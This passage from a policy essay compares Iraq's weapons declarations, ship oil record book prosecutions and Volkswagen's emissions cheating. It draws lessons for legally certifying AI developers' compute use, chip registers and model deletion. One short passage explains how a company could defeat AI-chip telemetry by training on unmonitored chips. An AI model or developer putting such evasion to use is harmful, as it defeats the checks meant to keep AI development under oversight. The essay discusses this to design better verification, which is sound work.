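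Many of the disclosures that followed came from Iraq's government, which evidently feared what Kamel would reveal. On 13 August UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, received a letter in which Iraq claimed that Kamel had ordered technical staff to withhold information without the knowledge of the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz. On 17 August Iraq withdrew its 4 August disclosure and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and that its program had involved more agents and sites than it had declared.

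On 20 August an Iraqi general suggested that Ekéus stop at a farm on his way to the airfield. His team found boxes in a locked chicken house there. They held more than half a million pages, along with microfiches, computer disks and missile parts. Most of the pages concerned the nuclear programme, but the rest included evidence about the nerve agent VX. Iraq had declared its VX work as a laboratory project that ran from April 1987 to September 1988. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had worked on VX from at least May 1985 until December 1990, and had made it on an industrial scale.

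Ekéus interviewed Kamel in Amman on 22 August. In UNSCOM's record of the interview, *Note for the File* (1995), Kamel confirms that Iraq had filled a few missile warheads with biological agents, and agrees when Ekéus suggests there were 25. This corroborated what Iraq had disclosed five days earlier. The rest of his testimony contradicted the view that Iraq still had an arsenal. Asked whether Iraq had destroyed the biological weapons and agents, he replied that "nothing remained". He also said that no missiles were left, although Iraq had kept the blueprints and production moulds and had hidden two launchers.

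Kamel was well placed to know, but his account was inconsistent. He said the destruction took place after the inspectors' first visits, then moments later said it happened before they arrived. He denied that Iraq had flight-tested chemical or biological warheads, then conceded that he might have forgotten a chemical test. Iraq admitted to three such tests the following month. A court would also have wanted testimony from someone who had destroyed the anthrax himself. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996, and members of his own clan killed him within days.

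Kamel's case also shows how easily a government can shift responsibility when nobody has signed. Iraq's leaders could blame all the concealment on him once he had left. If Tariq Aziz had certified the August disclosure, an investigator would at least have had to ask him what he had checked, though Aziz could still have said that Kamel deceived him.

The defection gave UNSCOM documents, admissions and better questions, but it did not lead to a declaration that UNSCOM could accept. UNSCOM (1995) reported in December that the new declarations Iraq had produced since the defection were not close to meeting its requirements. The next year, UNSCOM (1996) wrote that "relatively minor, but highly significant, quantities" remained unaccounted for. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. In its final accounting the following month, UNSCOM (1999) concluded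 that it could not draw up a material balance for the biological programme because it had no firm figures for how much Iraq had made or destroyed.

### Resolution 1441 and the declaration of December 2002

In November 2002, with the United States threatening war, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave Iraq thirty days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration". Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in the declaration *and* failure to comply with the resolution and cooperate fully in carrying it out would count as a "further material breach", meaning a violation serious enough to call the ceasefire into question.

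Read literally, the "and" meant that an error in the declaration was not enough on its own, and that Iraq also had to have failed to comply or cooperate. In other ways the clause was much harsher than a false-statement offence, because it did not require that anyone knew a statement was false and it counted even minor omissions. Whether the declaration was true still mattered, though, because a state cannot omit a stock of anthrax from its declaration if it has none.

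Inspections resumed on 27 November under UNSCOM's successor, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by former IAEA head Hans Blix. On 7 December Iraq delivered its declaration of about 12,000 pages, much of it repeated from earlier disclosures. Iraq claimed to have no banned weapons.

Blix's staff compared a document that Iraq had resubmitted with the earlier version and found that a table showing an import of about 650 kg of growth medium was missing. Someone had renumbered the pages, so Blix told the Council in January 2003 that the omission looked deliberate. He also reported that Iraq had declared using 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran in the 1980s, but an Iraqi air force document listed only 13,000. Iraq had no explanation for the other 6,500 bombs, which contained roughly 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

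In February Blix warned the Council against jumping to the conclusion that the 1,000 tonnes existed, though he could not rule it out either. His staff set out the remaining questions in clusters in UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues*, a 173-page working document dated 6 March 2003. One cluster concerned the R-400, an aerial bomb that Iraq had filled with biological agents. UNMOVIC could not verify how many Iraq had made and destroyed, so it could not rule out that some were left.

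By early March 2003, Iraq was cooperating more than before. It had begun excavating a site where it claimed to have destroyed bombs in 1991, and UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles, to give UN VX and anthrax* (2003) reported that it would soon propose a way to verify how much VX and anthrax it had disposed of. It was also destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles, which UNMOVIC had found to exceed the permitted range. Inspectors could easily verify this by watching bulldozers crush the missiles. On 7 March, according to the United Nations record, Blix estimated that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, and the IAEA reported no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

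The United States and Britain had already concluded that Iraq met both conditions in paragraph 4. In their draft of a further resolution, published by CBS News, they asserted that Iraq's declaration contained "false statements and omissions" and that Iraq had failed to cooperate. They never put the draft to a vote, and the invasion began on 20 March.

After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a largely American, British and Australian team, searched the country for more than a year. It reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles, though it did find a small number of chemical munitions left over from before the Gulf War. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and had probably got rid of its biological weapons and bulk agent in 1991 and 1992.

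### From "unaccounted for" to "hidden"

In a paper accusing Iraq of choosing "to conceal and to lie", the White House treated a gap in Iraq's records as evidence of undeclared biological agents. It cited UNSCOM's finding that Iraq had not verifiably accounted for at least 2,160 kg of growth medium. Under a heading about undeclared biological agents, it stated that this much medium could produce 26,000 litres of anthrax, three times what Iraq had declared.

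The calculation gives a maximum that depends on the assumed yield. It implies about 12 litres of anthrax per kilogram of medium. Blix estimated that the 650 kg in the missing table could have made about 5,000 litres, or less than 8 litres per kilogram, though the type of medium may explain some of the difference. More importantly, a stock could exist in 2003 only if Iraq had used the medium for anthrax rather than losing or discarding it, and if the anthrax had escaped the destruction of 1991 and remained potent for twelve years. The missing paperwork was not evidence that any of this had happened.

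Iraq had made its own claims of destruction almost impossible to check. In 1995 its officials said that the order to destroy the biological weapons had been oral, and none could give an exact date for the order or the destruction. They described moving the bombs to an airfield, adding chemicals to deactivate the contents, then blowing up the bombs, burning them and burying the remains. Staff at Al Hakam had poured the deactivated bulk agent into a septic tank and later dumped it on the site. In August 1995 Iraq showed inspectors where it said it had destroyed the warheads, but it later changed its account of the location.

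Excavators can recover and count bomb fragments, but the fragments do not show how full each bomb was. Iraq declared that it had produced 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax, put about 6,500 into munitions and destroyed just over 2,000. Those figures roughly balance, but all of them came from Iraq. It also declared that it had produced at least 19,000 litres of botulinum toxin, put nearly 10,000 into munitions and destroyed about 8,000, which leaves around 1,000 litres unaccounted for. That could have been a hidden reserve, or just the result of rounding and bad memory.

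The weakness of missing records as evidence is easier to see with numbers. Suppose an analyst in 2002 thinks it equally likely that Iraq secretly destroyed all its anthrax in 1991 and that it hid some. If Iraq hid some, the chance of finding no reliable record of its destruction is perhaps 90%. If it destroyed everything in secret on an oral order, the chance is still perhaps 80%. The lack of records should then raise the analyst's estimate that Iraq hid anthrax from 50% to

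0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

An analyst who started at 80% because Iraq had lied so often would rise only to 82% after considering the missing records. Nearly all the suspicion therefore comes from the history of lying.

Iraq's history gave inspectors a serious reason to doubt its declarations. It had falsely claimed to have destroyed items, including six missiles, and had said the same of all its documents until half a million pages appeared in a chicken house. Inspectors who had believed Iraq had also been wrong. *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities* reports that in June 1995 UNSCOM thought the uncertainties about missiles and chemical weapons did not fit a pattern of concealment. Two months later, UNSCOM learned that Iraq had been falsifying its accounts in both areas.

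The growth medium was much better evidence in 1995 than in 2003. In 1995 UNSCOM used it to argue that Iraq had once run a weapons programme. Iraq had admitted the import, and its innocent explanation did not fit the drum sizes, the types of medium, the shelf life or the forged paperwork. In 2003 governments used the medium still unaccounted for to argue that Iraq had weapons at that time. The documents and confessions of 1995 had shown that Iraq hid a programme, but not that it was hiding an arsenal, and Kamel had told UNSCOM that the arsenal was gone.

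People can also stay silent for reasons unrelated to hidden weapons. The Iraq Survey Group later reported that Iraqi scientists had dumped deactivated anthrax within sight of one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and had been too frightened to tell the regime. An accurate account of the disposal would have helped Iraq, but the scientists could have been killed for giving it.

### Certifying that something does not exist

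Suppose Iraqi law had required a senior scientist to certify the biological disclosure of August 1995 and the declaration of December 2002. In 1995 the scientist would have signed a denial that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. Iraq abandoned that denial within two weeks, and anyone who had helped to fill the 166 bombs with those agents knew it was false. In 2002 the scientist would have signed a statement that Iraq had no biological weapons. That statement was true, so no fair court could have convicted the scientist, even though the inspectors would still have listed the matter as unresolved and governments could still have gone to war over it.

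Iraq did not even have the law needed for such a case. In October 1995, UNSCOM complained that after almost four years Iraq had still not passed the legislation required by the monitoring plan, which would have banned Iraqi citizens from work on prohibited weapons. Iraqi representatives had repeatedly promised it within days or weeks.

The Council had put the burden of proof on Iraq, but in a criminal court the prosecutor would bear it. If an inspectorate referred a case with the finding "unaccounted for", the prosecutor would still have to show that the anthrax existed on the day of the signature.

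An honest executive may also hesitate to certify that "no prohibited material exists", because he may know that he ordered its destruction without knowing that everyone obeyed. Even if an honest mistake is not a crime, he may refuse to sign, or may add "to my knowledge". He can certify with far more confidence which items the company destroyed, when, how and in front of which witnesses, which places its staff searched afterwards, and which records are missing. The form should let him declare a gap in the account without penalty. Otherwise he will be tempted to invent a figure that makes it balance, as Iraq did.

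The problem is worse for an AI company that must delete a forbidden model. Unlike a destroyed bomb, which leaves fragments, a deleted file may leave no physical trace, and a copy could remain on a drive in somebody's desk. An executive cannot know that every copy is gone, but can certify which systems held the model, when it was deleted and who copied it, according to the company's logs. It would help a great deal if the company kept the model sealed until inspectors could watch the deletion. Resolution 687 similarly required Iraq to destroy its missiles under inspectors' supervision.

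## Ships' oil record books

No court has tried anyone for the false declarations of North Korea or Iraq, but the United States regularly imprisons ships' engineers for falsifying their oil record books, which the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL) requires them to keep. An inspection in an American port can lead to a fine for the shipping company and a prison term for the officer who falsified the book, even if the pollution took place on the other side of the Pacific.

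### What the crew records and who signs

Water collects in the bottom of a ship, the bilge, and mixes with oil from the engine room. The crew has to remove it before it reaches the machinery. MARPOL lets them discharge it into the sea if they first filter it to no more than 15 parts per million of oil. Otherwise they have to store it and hand it over in port. Some crews save time and money by pumping the untreated water overboard through a hose that bypasses the filter, which sailors call a "magic pipe".

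Judge Mendoza (2024), in *USA v. Korotkiy*, summarises the treaty's rules on the oil record book. Ships of 400 gross tons or more and oil tankers of 150 or more must carry one. The crew must record, "without delay", each disposal of sludge or bilge water, each refuelling, each failure of the filtering equipment, and any accidental discharge and the reasons for it. The officer in charge signs each completed operation, and the ship's captain (the "master" in maritime law) signs each completed page. The book must be available for inspection on board and be preserved for three years after the last entry.

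According to Judge Jolly in *United States of America v. Matthaios Fafalios* (2016), a captain who has to sign every page of the oil record book is more likely to notice irregularities, and prosecutors can more easily prove that he took part in any fraud.

Any country that has joined MARPOL may inspect foreign ships in its ports. In the United States, Coast Guard inspectors can examine the oil record book, the ship's equipment and the stored readings of the oil content meter, which measures how much oil is left in filtered water. They can also copy an entry and require the captain to certify the copy. The certification confirms that the copy matches the book, but it is little evidence that the entry itself is true.

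### How a false book becomes an American crime

If a Liberian ship dumps oily water on the high seas, the United States cannot prosecute anyone for the dumping. MARPOL gives that power to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. A port state, the country where the ship docks, can punish only violations in its own waters and must send evidence of any others to the flag state. Likewise, only Liberia can prosecute a false entry made in the ship's oil record book on the high seas.

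American prosecutors instead base their cases on the record book the ship carries when it arrives. The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, which Congress passed in 1980 to carry out MARPOL, makes it a felony to knowingly violate the treaty or the Coast Guard's regulations under it. The Act applies to foreign ships only in American waters. One regulation requires a ship to "maintain" an oil record book, which courts have interpreted as a duty to have an accurate book, or at least one that is not knowingly inaccurate, on entering an American port. A ship that sails into San Diego with a false book therefore breaks American law there, wherever the crew dumped the water and wrote the entries.

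The ship can break the law again at its next port. According to Marine Link, prosecutors first used this theory in 2006, against the owner and chief engineer of the tanker Pacific Ruby. They alleged eight offences, each in an American port.

Judge N. Randy Smith, who dissented from Mendoza's ruling, thought that "maintain" meant "preserve". He argued that the regulation already requires prompt and full entries, and that an engineer who fails to make one breaks that rule at sea, where only the flag state can punish him. MARPOL requires the book to be "preserved". Marine Link similarly argues that before 2006 neither the Coast Guard nor the Justice Department had read the regulation as going further than the treaty.

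Mendoza replied that nobody would say an accountant had maintained a ledger if its pages were blank. He also pointed out that port states cannot report violations to flag states if they cannot rely on the books. Four other federal appeals courts have reached the same conclusion, so the question is close to settled in practice. Smith's reading of the text is still reasonable, and the drafters could have avoided the argument with clearer wording. In civil-penalty cases, the U.S. Coast Guard already treats failing to record an operation and presenting a false book to inspectors as true as two separate violations. An AI law could explicitly make it a crime to present a false record to inspectors as true, so that prosecutions wouldn't depend on the meaning of "maintain".

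### The Donald

The Donald, a Liberian-flagged cargo ship with a German operator, left South Korea for San Diego on 14 May 2022. During the voyage its chief engineer, Denys Korotkiy, ordered the crew to dump untreated bilge water. They sent it into the sea through the sewage tank, according to the Justice Department's *Chief Engineer Convicted for Obstruction of Justice and Oil Record Book Offenses*. The second engineer emailed the Coast Guard and told the captain he had done so. Crew Mirror's *Chief Engineer Convicted in MARPOL Case After Crew Reports Discharges* dates the email to 27 May. Coast Guard officers boarded the ship when it arrived on 31 May.

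The inspectors found about two months without entries for bilge water. The Maritime Executive's *Chief Engineer Sentenced to Year in Jail for Obstructing USCG MARPOL Case* (2023) dates the gap from 2 March to 24 May, while the appeals court says it started on 22 March. The inspectors could compare the gap with the book's earlier entries, in which the crew had recorded transfers averaging about 5.8 gallons (22 litres) a day from October 2019 to February 2022. At that rate, about 365 gallons went unrecorded if the gap lasted 63 days, or about 480 gallons if it lasted 83.

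A gap in an oil record book proves only that nobody wrote anything down. The ship's alarm records showed that water in the engine-room bilge had repeatedly risen to dangerous levels, so there had been water to pump. Somebody must have pumped it out to keep the machinery from flooding. But the alarm records could not show where the water went, and a crew that had pumped it into the proper holding tank and forgotten to log it would have left the same evidence.

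The alarm records also cast doubt on two transfers that Korotkiy did record, on 25 and 28 May, when no alarm indicated that one was needed. This is weaker evidence, since a careful engineer may pump before an alarm sounds. The Coast Guard concluded that both entries were false and that the second engineer's email had probably prompted them. If the second engineer sent it on 27 May, Korotkiy must have either backdated the 25 May entry or had some other reason for making it.

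The second engineer provided evidence that the instruments could not. He told the Coast Guard that the water had gone into the sea on Korotkiy's orders, and he had a video that reportedly showed Korotkiy trying to clean the sewage tank and checking it for oil. Other crew members confirmed his account.

Investigators also found emails between the ship's senior officers and managers ashore. The Maritime Executive reports that the emails contained instructions to throw away handwritten notes once the book had been corrected, and to empty and clean the sewage tank and log the work as "routine cleaning". Someone also tried to get the second engineer to change his report. The emails were evidence of a cover-up and made it hard for the company to blame everything on one officer.

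In June 2023, a jury convicted Korotkiy of conspiracy to obstruct justice, obstruction, and failure to maintain an accurate oil record book. The judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Chief Engineer Sentenced to More Than a Year in Prison*. The operator pleaded guilty and received four years' probation. It also had to pay $1.25 million, including a $937,500 fine and $312,500 for marine conservation.

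Korotkiy had ordered the water dumped and had written the entries himself. This made the prosecutors' task easier than it would have been in a large company, where an executive may sign figures that reached him through several layers of staff.

### Presenting a book that others falsified

A signatory can also take over a fraud that others started. Fei Wang joined the bulk carrier ASL Singapore as chief engineer in or before October 2023, when the crew was already using a magic pipe. According to Baird Maritime's *Bulker crewman pleads guilty in US court*, the dumping continued under him and the crew never used the ship's separator properly. The ship reached New Orleans in February 2024, and Coast Guard inspectors reviewed its books.

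In January 2025 Wang admitted that he had presented the books knowing they contained fraudulent entries and left out the dumping. He was responsible for the false books he handed over, even though the practice had started before his time. The U.S. Attorney's Office in New Orleans reported that he was sentenced to three months in prison and three years of supervised release. The ship's owner and operator pleaded guilty the following month.

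The same approach would be useful for AI records. A new head of computing at an AI developer might take over a register that omits some chips and claim that a predecessor compiled it. If the law punishes knowingly presenting a false register, investigators don't have to work out who first left the chips out, but they still have to prove that the new manager knew the register was false.

In August 2026 a court in Pennsylvania sentenced the owner and the operator of the container ship MSC Samira III to a combined $1.75 million fine and four years' probation, after each company pleaded guilty to two counts. The Ritz Herald's *Shipping Firms Fined $1.75 Million for Concealing Oily Waste Discharges* reports that senior engine-room officers directed illegal discharges between June 2024 and January 2025, and that the crew presented the false oil record book on two visits to Philadelphia. The ship's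 second engineer, who held the same rank as the informant on the Donald, had also pleaded guilty and was due to be sentenced in September.

Prison terms in these cases are fairly short, and not every defendant receives one. Winston & Strawn's *New Jersey Judge Lowers the Boom on Chief Engineer* (2016), a note by an American law firm, describes a chief engineer's eight-month sentence as notably severe because other foreign seafarers had received probation or credit for time already spent in the country. The Justice Department's *Shipping Companies Sentenced to $2M Criminal Penalty for Concealing Oil Discharge* reports that the captain of the tanker P/S Dream also received eight months in prison.

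### Asking for a written denial

In late March 2008, Coast Guard officers in Boston inspected the tanker Nautilus because their colleagues in St. Croix had become suspicious of it. They found that neither the incinerator nor the oily water separator worked reliably, which raised the question of what the crew had been doing with its waste. The inspectors then asked the chief engineer for a written statement that he had never ordered anyone to pump sludge or oily water overboard, which gave them a second statement to compare with the evidence.

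The chief engineer gave them a statement. Winston & Strawn's *Spanish Chief Engineer Indicted For False Statement and Failure to Maintain ORB* (2008) reports that the Coast Guard later concluded that both the statement and the oil record book were false, and that a federal court in Massachusetts indicted him in September on one count for each. The false-statement charge carried up to five years in prison and the record-book charge up to six. An indictment is only an accusation, but this one shows how prosecutors can charge a false statement separately from a false record.

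A written denial avoids several of the problems with a logbook. The engineer makes it in port, to an American official, so jurisdiction is not in dispute. It concerns his own conduct, so he can hardly argue that he relied on someone else's figures. Inspectors choose the question after they have seen the equipment, so they can word it precisely and rule out obvious evasions. A routine AI certification would have to cover a whole quarter or year in general terms. But if inspectors later found an unexplained rise in power use on 12 March, they could ask the executive to state who authorised the work that night and whether it involved training a model.

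Defence lawyers could fairly call this a trap if inspectors already have proof and only want to add a charge. A frightened person may also foolishly deny something and take it back an hour later if given the chance. Inspectors should therefore tell the executive that a false answer is a crime, provide a translation if needed, and allow time to check the records. They must also accept that he may refuse to answer.

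### The wrong person in the dock

The Trident Navigator case exposed a gap in the regulation. In December 2013, the bilge tank of this Marshall Islands cargo ship was almost full. Its chief engineer, Matthaios Fafalios, ordered the crew to pump the contents into the sea and did not record the discharge. Two crew members told the Coast Guard after the ship reached New Orleans. When inspectors came aboard, Fafalios tried to hide documents and ordered his engineers to lie, according to the Justice Department's *Cargo Ship Chief Engineer Convicted of Environmental Crimes*.

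The operator pleaded guilty and agreed with prosecutors on an account of events, which Fafalios disputed. Winston & Strawn's *Magic Pipe Leads to Engine Room Chase and Obstruction Charges* (2014) summarises the agreed account. In that account, a fitter photographed the magic pipe with his phone, and Fafalios chased him around the engine room, took the phone and had another man delete the picture. The fitter went to the captain, but Fafalios denied everything and the captain took no further action.

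In December 2014 a jury convicted Fafalios of obstruction, witness tampering and failing to maintain the oil record book. He appealed only against the last conviction, and in March 2016 the appeals court set it aside. The regulation requires the officer in charge of an operation to record and sign it, and makes the "master or other person having charge of the ship" responsible for maintaining the record. Fafalios had to record the dumping "without delay", so the court considered his failure to do so a complete offence while the ship was still in international waters. The captain's duty to maintain the record continued into New Orleans, but the government conceded that Fafalios was not the captain.

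Prosecutors warned that an engineer could now deceive his captain and that neither would be guilty, since the captain would not know the book was false. Jolly was unconvinced, because investigators would probably ask the engineer whether the book was accurate, and if he said it was, he could face an obstruction charge, as Fafalios had. The government could also charge an engineer with helping the captain commit the offence. If the Coast Guard still saw a loophole, it could amend its own regulation.

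The indictment against Korotkiy was different. Prosecutors charged him with causing the failure to maintain the Donald's oil record book, under a general law on people who bring about a crime through others. He too argued that he was not the captain. Mendoza replied that this made no difference to the charge, and the conviction stood.

The repair works, but it makes a simple accusation harder to explain to a jury, and not every legal system has an equivalent law. An AI statute could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose it made "the developer" responsible for keeping accurate computing records, required the head of each data centre to sign them, and had the chief executive certify an annual summary. If the head of a data centre knowingly left out a training run, the chief executive might certify a false summary without knowing it, and the head of the data centre might have no legal duty for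 that summary. The statute should make everyone who signs responsible for the statement they signed, and require them to correct it if they learn it is wrong.

### Instruments that agree with the lie

An engineer who expects inspectors to check the meter can falsify that record as well. In late 2021 the chief engineer of the bulk carrier Longshore had his crew pump oily water into the sewage tank and from there into the sea. He then had them put the same quantity of clean sea water into the bilge holding tank and ran it through the pollution-control equipment. The Justice Department's *Vessel Operator and Chief Engineer Convicted for Oily Bilge Water Discharge Offense* gives the amount as about 9,600 gallons (36,000 litres). The equipment correctly recorded processing that much water, so an inspector who compared only the volumes would have found nothing wrong.

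On another tanker, the Evridiki, the oil record book's entries matched the data on the oil content meter's memory chip because the crew had bypassed the meter during discharges. Inspectors grew suspicious anyway because the meter's readings were implausibly low. The Justice Department's *Oil Tanker Owner and Operator Sentenced for Obstructing Justice* reports that the ship's owner and operator were convicted at trial on all charges, including making false statements to inspectors.

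Hardware telemetry from AI chips has the same weakness if the operator controls what reaches the sensor. A company could run harmless work on monitored chips and do its forbidden training on others. To detect this, inspectors would need either a measurement the company could not arrange in advance, such as the entire site's power use, or someone who knew about the other chips.

### Paying for evidence

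Most of the well-known oil record cases began with evidence from a crew member. Judge Smith reviewed six that had reached the federal appeals courts and found that none had started with a discrepancy in the book. The first evidence came from crew members in five and from the meter on the Evridiki in the sixth. Mendoza objected that appeals cases may not be typical of routine inspections. The objection is fair, and the Nautilus investigation seems to have begun with inspectors' own suspicions. Even so, the book appears to be more useful for convicting people than for discovering what they did.

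The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships gives crews a strong reason to report violations, because a court may award up to half of a fine to the person whose information led to the conviction. For the $937,500 fine in the Donald case, the maximum award would be $468,750, several years' pay for most ships' officers. Companies pay nearly all of the money collected in fines. Wang, for instance, had to pay only a $200 court charge.

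The award affects both the amount and the kind of evidence investigators receive. A seaman who hopes for a share of the fine has good reason to film the hose, note the date and save a copy, since his word alone may not produce a conviction. The Justice Department says one crew member on the P/S Dream sent the Coast Guard videos of the discharge and the oil on the water, and another handed over a recording of an officer discussing it. Such evidence also protects the informant against officers who want him to change his story.

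Defence lawyers complain that the award buys testimony. The witness gets nothing unless there is a conviction, so he has a motive to exaggerate. He may also let the dumping continue while he collects evidence, or wait until the ship is near an American port instead of telling the company. Exaggeration is a serious concern when a case depends on one person's word. Jurors can hear about the award and discount his testimony, but they may find it hard to know by how much. This mattered less in the Donald case, because the alarm records and the managers' emails supported the second engineer, and nobody stood to earn a reward for them. Such evidence does not answer the objection about delay, but a law could reduce that problem by also rewarding people who report to the company first, provided that the company then informs the authorities.

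By contrast, an AI engineer who owns shares in the developer may lose more from a public scandal than half of a $1 million fine would pay, and may struggle to find another job in a small industry. The award would have to be a share of a penalty large enough to matter to the company. But the larger the award, the harder defence lawyers would argue that the testimony was bought.

### What only a port state can do

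The treaty provides the standard book, the signatures and the right to inspect. Nearly all the risk to the person who signs comes from the United States, which has made a false book a felony, pays informants, and will prosecute foreigners who work for foreign companies on foreign ships. If US prosecutors had left these cases to Liberia, the Marshall Islands or Cyprus, the outcome would have depended on governments that compete for shipowners' registration fees.

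The United States can do this because the ship brings the evidence, the witnesses and the suspect into port together. Jolly notes that the government can also refuse to let the ship leave until its owner posts a bond for the likely fine. The chief engineer in Winston & Strawn's 2016 example had been in the country for 22 months when a judge sentenced him. A company that wants to keep trading with the United States cannot easily ignore an American court, and its probation may require it to change how it runs every ship that calls there.

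Prosecutors do not always need to rely on the record book. The crew of the Gannet Bulker dumped about 10,000 gallons (38,000 litres) while the ship was anchored near New Orleans, which was a crime in its own right because it happened in American waters. A crew member reported the discharge to the Coast Guard through social media. The Justice Department's *United States v. Eagle Ship Management, LLC, et al* records a $1.75 million fine in October 2025 and a prison sentence for the chief engineer.

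Unlike a ship, an AI data centre does not enter foreign ports, but its owner may want to sell its services in another country. That country could require foreign AI developers to file a signed certification with its regulator as a condition of doing business. Filing a knowingly false certification would then be an offence in that country, even if the training had taken place elsewhere. The regulator could fine the company or bar it from the market.

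An AI executive would be much harder to bring to court than a ship's engineer, because the executive can file from home while the engineer has to sail into port with his record book. Extradition usually requires the act to be a crime in both countries, and many states do not hand over their own citizens. A government that had ordered the concealment would certainly refuse. A hostile state could also abuse the arrangement by prosecuting a visiting executive over an honest mistake to put pressure on a rival. American and Chinese negotiators would each have to decide whether to give the other country's courts that power over their own executives.

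## Volkswagen, Davis-Besse and HealthSouth: proving what a signatory knew

Unlike a ship's chief engineer, the executive who signs for a large company may never have seen the facts firsthand. American prosecutors faced this problem with the carmaker Volkswagen, the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant and the healthcare company HealthSouth. In all three cases they could show fairly easily that the company had given the authorities false information, but proving which people had known was much harder. A jury acquitted HealthSouth's chief executive even though he had signed for the company.

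### What Volkswagen certified and what its cars emitted

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new car model in the United States. In a signed application, it must report the results of standard laboratory tests and describe and justify every device that changes how the emission controls work. A device that weakens the controls in normal driving without a good reason is a "defeat device", and the EPA will not certify a car that has one. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) certifies cars separately for sale in that state.

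The Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Volkswagen reproduces a statement that a company representative signed to accompany its applications. The signatory promised that the emission controls would not, "to the best of the Volkswagen Group's information and belief", cause pollution that created an unreasonable risk to health. A prosecutor could do little with such a vague sentence. The applications were false in a more specific way, because they did not disclose software that recognised the standard test from the pattern of driving. The software kept emissions within the limit during a test but made the controls far less effective on the road, where the cars released much more nitrogen oxide, which irritates the lungs. The Clean Air Act makes it a crime to knowingly omit material information from a required filing, so an applicant who does this can be prosecuted even if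 every statement in the filing is literally true.

The EPA's routine checks of cars already in use had found nothing wrong. The discrepancy emerged from a small project that the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, commissioned from West Virginia University. CAFEE (2019), the university's engine research centre, reports that it proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) put portable measuring equipment on three diesel cars, a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and drove them on set routes in California. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* adds that one car also covered nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and that two of the three were tested in CARB's laboratory.

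The Volkswagens met the standard in the laboratory, but WVU Today (2015) reported that on the road one gave off 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and the other 5 to 20 times. The higher figures were for the Jetta. The limit was 0.07 grams per mile over the car's useful life, so the Jetta was giving off between about 1 and 2.5 grams per mile.

Road measurements alone do not prove cheating, since any diesel can pollute more on a steep hill than in a laboratory. But the BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so the routes did not explain the Volkswagens' high emissions. The same Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory, which meant something in them worked differently there. The measurements could not show who at Volkswagen knew about it.

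### Seventeen months of false explanations

Some Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. CARB then asked the company to explain them, and asked more specific questions when the answers did not satisfy it. An arms inspector would resolve a discrepancy in much the same way, but here the company already knew the cause. According to the facts Volkswagen later accepted in its agreement with the Department of Justice, senior engineers decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In April, a task force briefed one of them on the fines Volkswagen could face for each car if regulators discovered the software. In October, employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems accounted for the difference.

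Volkswagen also offered repairs, one of which improved its software for cheating on emissions tests. Some cars had developed faults, and engineers suspected that they were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. The engineers had the software check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, which nobody does in a laboratory test. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that this 2014 update would improve the cars, but did not mention that it also made them better at detecting a test.

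A false explanation of this kind can be better evidence against a person than the original certification. An office in Michigan prepared the applications, and someone there could have signed one of these long technical documents without knowing about the software. But the engineers who prepared the October answers had spent months on the single question of why the two sets of measurements differed. An AI inspectorate should therefore ask for a named person to sign each explanation of a discrepancy, and should keep every version.

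CARB got the truth after it threatened not to approve the 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, two senior engineers approved a script that concealed the software from CARB at a meeting the next day. At the meeting, an employee disobeyed his instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently in the laboratory than on the road. On 3 September, a supervisor formally admitted that the cars had a defeat device, but implied that he had only just learned of it. The EPA announced the violation on 18 September.

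### Emails, meetings and deleted files

The best evidence of knowledge came from inside the company. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that a function borrowed from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, was "pure" cycle-beating, meaning that its only purpose was to defeat the test, and that they absolutely could not use it in that form. That November, employees explained the device to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand, who told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. In July 2012 engineers used a document to explain the software to two other supervisors, who each told them to destroy it.

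In August and September 2015, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents. An in-house lawyer had told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and that they should "check" what they had, which several took as a hint to delete files. Volkswagen later recovered many of the documents. The deletions led to an obstruction charge against the company, and they suggest that the people responsible understood what the documents would show.

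Volkswagen agreed not to contradict this account, but the supervisors, whom the agreement identifies only by letters, made no such promise and could dispute it at their own trials.

The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* records that the company pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction and importing goods by means of false statements. It paid $2.8 billion in criminal fines and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. Two employees went to prison in the United States. James Liang, an engineer who helped design the software, received 40 months. Oliver Schmidt, who had run the Michigan office and misled a CARB official in August 2015, received seven years. The FBI had arrested him in Florida at the end of a holiday. Most of the others charged were in Germany, which does not normally extradite its citizens to the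 United States.

German prosecutors brought their own case. Connor (2025), in *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*, reports that a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers in May 2025 after a trial of almost four years. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reports that Jens Hadler, who led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, was sentenced to four and a half years, and Hanno Jelden, a senior engineer, to two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences. All four were convicted of defrauding car buyers, so the court did not need proof that anyone had submitted or signed a false certification to an American agency.

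### Davis-Besse's letters and the inspection tapes

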